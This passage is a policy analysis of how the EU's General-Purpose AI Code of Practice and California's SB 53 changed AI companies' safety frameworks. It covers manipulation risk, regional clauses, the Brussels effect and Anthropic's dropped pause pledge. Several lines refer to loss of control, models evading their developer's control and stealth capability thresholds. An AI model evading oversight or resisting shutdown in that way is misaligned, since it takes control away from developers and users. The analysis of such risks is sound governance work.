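- It will regularly assess the risks of models that it uses internally and, as appropriate, send the authorities a summary.
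- It will review the framework at least once a year.
- It is developing a protocol through which employees can anonymously report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk. SB 53's section on whistleblowers contains the same phrase.

Meta's new framework covers three areas of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. It does not include harmful manipulation. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on the model launched alongside the framework, assesses the same three areas. Meta comes closest to manipulation with a scenario in which AI automates long-running scams and causes large financial losses. This is more like theft by false pretence, which is in California's law, than the distortion of beliefs described in the Code.

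Meta added loss of control, which both the Code and California's law cover, but left manipulation out of its main risks. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all included manipulation. One would expect this pattern if the Code caused companies to add manipulation.

Meta does have its own reason for omitting manipulation. To qualify for its framework, an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irremediable. Meta uses other processes to deal with harms that unfold gradually, which may well include the manipulation of public opinion. OpenAI had also decided that persuasion didn't meet its criteria, but unlike Meta it had signed the Code, and it still listed manipulation in its compliance document.

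Meta alone is a small comparison group, and NVIDIA covers manipulation without having signed the Code. Meta is also subject to EU influence, because the AI Act applies to the models it places on the EU market. Meta defines loss of control as losing the ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" AI systems, which adds one verb to the Code's list. SB 53 mentions loss of control but doesn't define it, and its definition of catastrophic risk addresses control only where a model evades the control of its developer or user. Meta also uses the Code's terms "serious incidents" and "near misses".

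CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might indicate the norms that would shape global expectations. Meta's wording fits that prediction. It also makes shared wording weaker evidence that a company changed its framework to meet the Code, since a company can use the Code's vocabulary without having accepted its commitments.

Meta's framework is more precise than the signatories' in one respect. It gives an example of numerical limits for release that outsiders can check, though the limits are lenient. The example uses BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. To be acceptable for release, a model above Meta's lowest risk level must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers try to get around its safeguards.

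Neither law requires numerical limits. SB 53 may even discourage them, because a company that publishes a limit makes its own breaches easier to prove. The risk of a penalty could help explain why xAI deleted its two limits in June 2026. However, xAI had kept both in the version it wrote specifically for SB 53, and Meta published its numbers under the same law. There is no direct evidence that the penalty led to xAI's deletion.

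### Did the Code only record what companies already did?

A rival explanation is that neither the Code nor California's law changed the frameworks much. On this view, developers shaped the Code and then committed to what they were already doing.

There is good evidence that developers already followed many of these practices before the rules required them. Stelling and colleagues found precedents from at least five companies for most of the measures in the Code's third draft. All twelve companies on METR's list had provisions for updating their frameworks, so regular review was not new. California's legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, though an inconsistent one. Anthropic says much of its compliance document evolved from practices it had followed for years.

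The industry had also largely agreed on the main risks. In June 2025, a month before the Code, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described an emerging consensus among developers on CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. These roughly match three of the Code's four named risks.

The evidence that developers shaped the text is weaker. According to the chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting for nine months. Developers could still have influenced them. But the Code would overlap with the companies' published policies in much the same way if the experts had borrowed the best parts of those policies without any lobbying.

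Existing practice also can't explain why companies added risks such as manipulation to their frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's three areas of consensus don't include manipulation, and no large signatory's framework covered it in July 2025.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code also counts against the rival explanation. Meta's framework already had more detailed scenarios than the signatories' frameworks, and Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. It presumably saw some disadvantage in doing so, although its concern may have been legal exposure rather than extra safety work.

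The explanation fits outside evaluation much better. The Code requires far more outside evaluation than the companies had promised, but they barely changed their public wording. The Code's influence is easier to see where a company could respond by adding a risk to a list than where it would have had to promise outsiders access to its models before release.

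## Do the stricter rules apply outside the EU?

Most of the new wording in the published frameworks isn't limited to Europe. Google and xAI each have one framework with no regional limit, and Anthropic and OpenAI apply their new risk categories to all the models their compliance documents cover. The main exceptions are duties to report to the AI Office and OpenAI's arrangements for European oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't revise their voluntary policies to match the Code. OpenAI's appears unchanged, and Anthropic removed the most demanding pledge from its own in February 2026.

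### The Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to shape products and laws beyond its borders. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied her work to AI while the AI Act was still a proposal. They distinguish two forms of the effect:

- In a *de facto* effect, companies sell the product they built for the EU in other countries too, because a second version would cost more than it earned.
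- In a *de jure* effect, other governments adopt rules modelled on the EU's.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had both effects. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected the same for parts of the AI Act, but most of their forecast concerned "high-risk" systems such as medical devices. They wrote only that general-purpose models "may also experience" a de facto effect, since developers might want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default. The *Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anderljung as a working-group vice-chair, which gives him a stake in its influence, but he made the forecast three years earlier.

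Five conditions make a de facto effect more likely, and the Code meets some of them better than others:

- **A large market that multinational companies serve.** The largest signatories all sell in the EU and elsewhere.
- **Stricter rules than other places have.** The Code demands more than California's SB 53 on manipulation and outside testing.
- **A capable regulator.** The AI Office has only had enforcement powers since August 2026, so it is too early to judge.
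- **Customers who stay when compliance makes a product dearer or worse.** Extra testing before release barely changes what a customer gets, but stricter refusals might.
- **A high cost of making separate versions.** This varies from one duty to the next.

There is less evidence of a de jure effect, in which other governments copy EU rules. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to do so. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models, but those laws may not be based on the EU's rules. Anthropic (2026) writes that the principles behind the companies' voluntary frameworks helped to inform state laws and the EU Code. Any similarities could therefore come from the companies' own policies. California's law also omits manipulation, the risk that most clearly came from the Code.

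### Testing spreads more easily than reporting

Siegmann and Anderljung call it "early forking" when a company changes a fundamental feature of a product early in its development and then has to maintain two versions. The earlier in development a rule applies, the more a separate version costs.

According to the Commission guidelines that METR quotes in its example Framework, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, and the provider must assess and reduce systemic risk continuously from then on. A company that trains a model in California for a worldwide launch therefore has EU duties during training, months before any European customer can use the model.

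Suppose a company's tests show that the model it plans to sell in every country gives too much help with dangerous pathogens. If the company retrains the model to refuse such requests, the simplest course is to release the retrained version everywhere. Keeping the more dangerous version for American customers would mean testing and maintaining two models, and would be hard to defend after an attack.

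Safeguards outside the model, such as filters, identity checks and account monitoring, are easier to vary by location because they run on the company's servers. This matters most for manipulation, because OpenAI prefers to deal with that risk by monitoring use after release. Manipulation can also do local harm, and the Code's stated objective is protection against "harmful effects of AI in the Union", so a company might watch for interference in a French election more closely than in a Kenyan one. OpenAI's framework doesn't divide its monitoring this way, but the technology would allow it. There is less room to vary safeguards against pathogens by location, since an outbreak can cross borders.

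A company saves nothing by sending other governments the report it wrote for the AI Office, and doing so increases its risk of leaks and legal claims. Siegmann and Anderljung did include record-keeping among the requirements for high-risk systems that were particularly likely to spread outside the EU. That is plausible for the records themselves, since a company that logs its evaluations for the EU has those logs for every market, but the Code gives only the AI Office the right to ask for them.

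### OpenAI's European clauses

OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to any model that SB 53 classes as a frontier model or that the AI Act classes as having systemic risk. Its risk categories, its tiers and its rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk have no regional limit. Three other promises are narrower:

- OpenAI promises to update a Model Report when its reasoning no longer holds, but only for models "subject to the EU AI Act". The promise to consider an update every six months comes directly afterwards. It doesn't repeat the limit, though one of its exceptions cites the Code.
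- The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". A separate American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with SB 53.
- The plan that OpenAI promises for correcting departures applies only to the Code, not to SB 53.

The limit on report updates depends on the model, not on where the user lives, so it mainly excludes models that OpenAI never offers in the EU. A model that OpenAI sells in both France and Brazil is subject to the Act, so Brazilian users also benefit if OpenAI reassesses it and adds safeguards. However, Brazil's government has no right under the Code to see the updated report.

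The limit on oversight could matter more, because the published text gives the Irish board no stated power over a launch in the United States, even if the board considers a model too dangerous. OpenAI could withhold that model from Europe and release it elsewhere without obviously breaking its framework, as long as the people deciding on the American launch judged the risk acceptable.

OpenAI also limits its framework by how it uses a model. Its risk procedures apply to models it has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI doesn't specify which cases. This limit affects the EU's reach, though it isn't regional, because a model that OpenAI uses only internally isn't on the European market, and lawyers dispute how far the AI Act covers such models. SB 53 expressly requires a framework to address the risks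 of internal use, so California's law may be more useful for these models.

Commitments made under the Code could also become enforceable in the United States through California's SB 53. OpenAI's document is also its framework under that law, so the state's attorney general might be able to enforce a commitment that OpenAI wrote for the EU. However, SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, and a court could decide that it doesn't cover manipulation. The possibility of enforcement in California might explain the European clauses, since without them a missed update to a Model Report could also violate SB 53.

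### Google, xAI and Anthropic

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has no clause limiting any part of it to the EU. It requires internal approval for any "external deployment" of a model at its capability levels, and defines that term as a release to anyone outside Google. A launch in Japan therefore needs the same approval as one in Germany. In any country, Google may skip the full capability assessment for a small, low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

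Google also dropped its old condition that it might follow its protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones, though it still argues in version 3.1 that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. It kept a narrower exception, under which it may lower the security it recommends for a model if comparable public models have weaker protection. Google's rules are therefore the same wherever its customers live, but how strict they are can depend on what its competitors do.

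xAI likewise sets no European limit. It even describes the possible harms from its models under the Code's five general headings, from public health to society as a whole. One borrowed phrase leaves a gap, however. xAI promises to go ahead with "the making available on the market" of a model only if the risks are acceptable. In the AI Act, that phrase refers to supplying a model on the EU market, and xAI doesn't define it. On a narrow reading, the ban on risky releases would apply only in Europe. A worldwide reading is more natural, because xAI also makes its evaluations a precondition for releasing models "for public use".

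xAI's promise to report incidents does vary by country. Because it depends on the applicable law, xAI has promised nothing to governments that have no reporting rule. OpenAI's wording is a little broader, because it also considers whether to contact outsiders when no law requires it.

Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of its *Frontier Compliance Framework* didn't mention the EU, but two months later Anthropic listed the EU Code among the rules it addresses through the framework and other public documents. Anthropic describes the framework as covering its "frontier models", without naming a region, so the tiers for manipulation seem to apply to Claude everywhere. The full text could still contain limits that Anthropic's summary leaves out.

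### Did the voluntary policies follow?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has apparently not changed since before the Code, and it still has no category for manipulation.

Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It kept version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force for another seven months, then published five versions between February and July 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an entry for each of the five, and none mentions the Code.

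This was deliberate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Where the law requires something more or different, Anthropic will cover it in "separate documents".

| Subject | When Anthropic signed | Since version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of a model without adequate safeguards | A duty to delay in only two situations | Looser |
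| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public overviews | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all public models | Stricter |
| Outside review | Expert input and a review of procedure | Also a review of some Risk Reports | Stricter |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Unchanged |

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to something the Code requires. Like the Code's Model Reports, they explain why the company considers a model's risks justified. Anthropic publishes them at least as often as the Code usually requires companies to update Model Reports for their most capable models. Readers anywhere can see redacted versions. The Code may have encouraged the practice, but Anthropic traces the idea to a report on its safeguards from May 2025, two months before the EU published the Code.

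On security, a gap can persist between a voluntary policy and the Code. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. The Code's minimum security goal covers insiders, without excepting sophisticated ones. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic still bases its plan for chemical and biological weapons on the ASL-3 protections. It plans stronger measures against insiders, such as using AI to search logs of all critical development work for suspicious behaviour, but lists them under the threshold for automated research. Its compliance document may contain a stricter rule.

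### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it not to train or release models unless it had put adequate safeguards in place. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. It "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a model in two situations:

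1. Anthropic is clearly ahead. It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes it has lost its significant lead.
2. All competitors with such models are careful. If there is strong evidence that each of them can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own models until it can.

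"Highly capable" refers only to automated research here, as it does in Anthropic's promise of outside reviews. A model that was dangerous only because it could help people make biological weapons would therefore trigger neither promise. Anthropic plans separate safeguards for that risk.

The two situations also don't cover a likely case, in which Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models and one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic wouldn't be ahead, and its competitors wouldn't all be careful, so the policy wouldn't oblige it to delay. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This is a statement of intent, and Anthropic described the changes in that version of the policy as mostly clarifications.

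Its main argument for the rewrite is that total risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also gives three practical reasons:

- Tests often can't show whether a model has passed a threshold. Its models do well on most quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, but these tests don't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.
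- Governments have acted slowly, and the political mood has shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- A single company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the future safeguards weakly enough to meet them easily. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and it is better to back away from a pledge openly than to hide the change.

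There is still a good case against the change. A promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing hard. If the promise lapses once a careless rival catches up, it gives the public little protection in the race it was meant to restrain. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether it is ahead and whether its rivals are careful, and it has a large commercial interest in the answer.

Anthropic's own review of the old policy supports this objection. Anthropic says that having to meet the policy's ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons. The new *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals, but Anthropic says they are not "hard commitments", and missing one doesn't stop a release. The argument about collective action is strongest for safeguards that no company can build alone, so it gives Anthropic less reason to give up its pledge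 on safeguards it could build itself.

The Code still forbids Anthropic from proceeding with unacceptable risk, and this rule has no explicit exception for a company whose rivals go ahead. The Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, lets Anthropic justify a release partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

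These two rules could conflict if Anthropic concluded that a model was dangerous but added little to the existing danger. Its voluntary policy could then allow the release, while the AI Office could object that the risk itself was unacceptable. Anthropic writes its own acceptance criteria under the Code, so it could try to include the comparison with rivals in them too. If the AI Office rejected that, Anthropic would have to improve the safeguards, delay the model everywhere, or launch it only outside the EU.

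### What releases and system cards could show

A manipulation test in a public system card would be good evidence of a worldwide change, because the card describes the model that customers in every country use. It is unclear whether the 2026 cards contain such tests, and a missing result would mean something different for each company.

Google's model cards are the most likely to include a manipulation test result, because its framework promises such a test before a new frontier model's first external release. OpenAI prefers monitoring to testing for this risk, so an OpenAI card without a result would be consistent with its framework. Anthropic's voluntary policy doesn't cover manipulation, so it would publish results only if its compliance document called for them or it chose to.

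A release that a developer delayed or changed only in the EU would instead suggest that the stricter rules apply only there. The Code gives companies one reason to consider a later EU release, because outside evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days before a model goes on the EU market. A company that finished a model on 1 June 2026 could launch it in the United States that day and in the EU on 29 June, after the evaluators had had their 20 business days. It would gain four weeks of American sales, but it might have to explain to the AI Office why it had sold the model elsewhere before the tests were complete.

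Otherwise, the Code gives developers little reason to launch on a separate date in Europe. The AI Office doesn't have to approve a model before launch, and it can agree to receive the full Model Report afterward. It isn't known whether any developer has delayed or altered a 2026 model only in the EU because of the Code. A later European launch wouldn't by itself prove that the Code caused the delay, since data protection law or a shortage of computing power could also explain it.

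### Where each change applies

In the table, "global in text" means the public wording doesn't limit the measure to Europe, and "visible in global practice" means a company has already applied the measure to models it offers worldwide. "Confined to EU duties" means only the EU's rules clearly require the measure.

| Strengthening | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation as a named risk at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Global in text | None of the four limits it to the EU in public |
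| Google's threshold for manipulation | Global in text | It applies before any release outside Google |
| Manipulation tests in the system cards of 2026 models | Unknown | The companies' frameworks don't settle whether the cards report them |
| OpenAI's tiers for loss of control and Google's level for stealth | Global in text | They describe what a model can do, wherever people use it |
| xAI's ban on proceeding with unacceptable risk | Global in text | The borrowed phrase about the market leaves some doubt |
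| Stricter security goals at Google and xAI | Global in text | Neither company limits them to the EU |
| Independent tests of each systemic risk before release | Confined to EU duties | No public framework firmly promises them |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's access to the company | Visible in global practice | Anthropic doesn't attribute either to the Code |
| OpenAI's updates to Model Reports | Confined to EU duties | They cover models subject to the AI Act, though users elsewhere may benefit |
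| Incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Confined to EU duties | Elsewhere, OpenAI and xAI follow whatever deadlines apply |
| Oversight by OpenAI Ireland's board, and OpenAI's plans to correct departures from the Code | Confined to EU duties | OpenAI ties both to the EU in its text |
| Delays or restrictions on a release because of the Code | Unknown | Companies don't always explain when and where they release a model |
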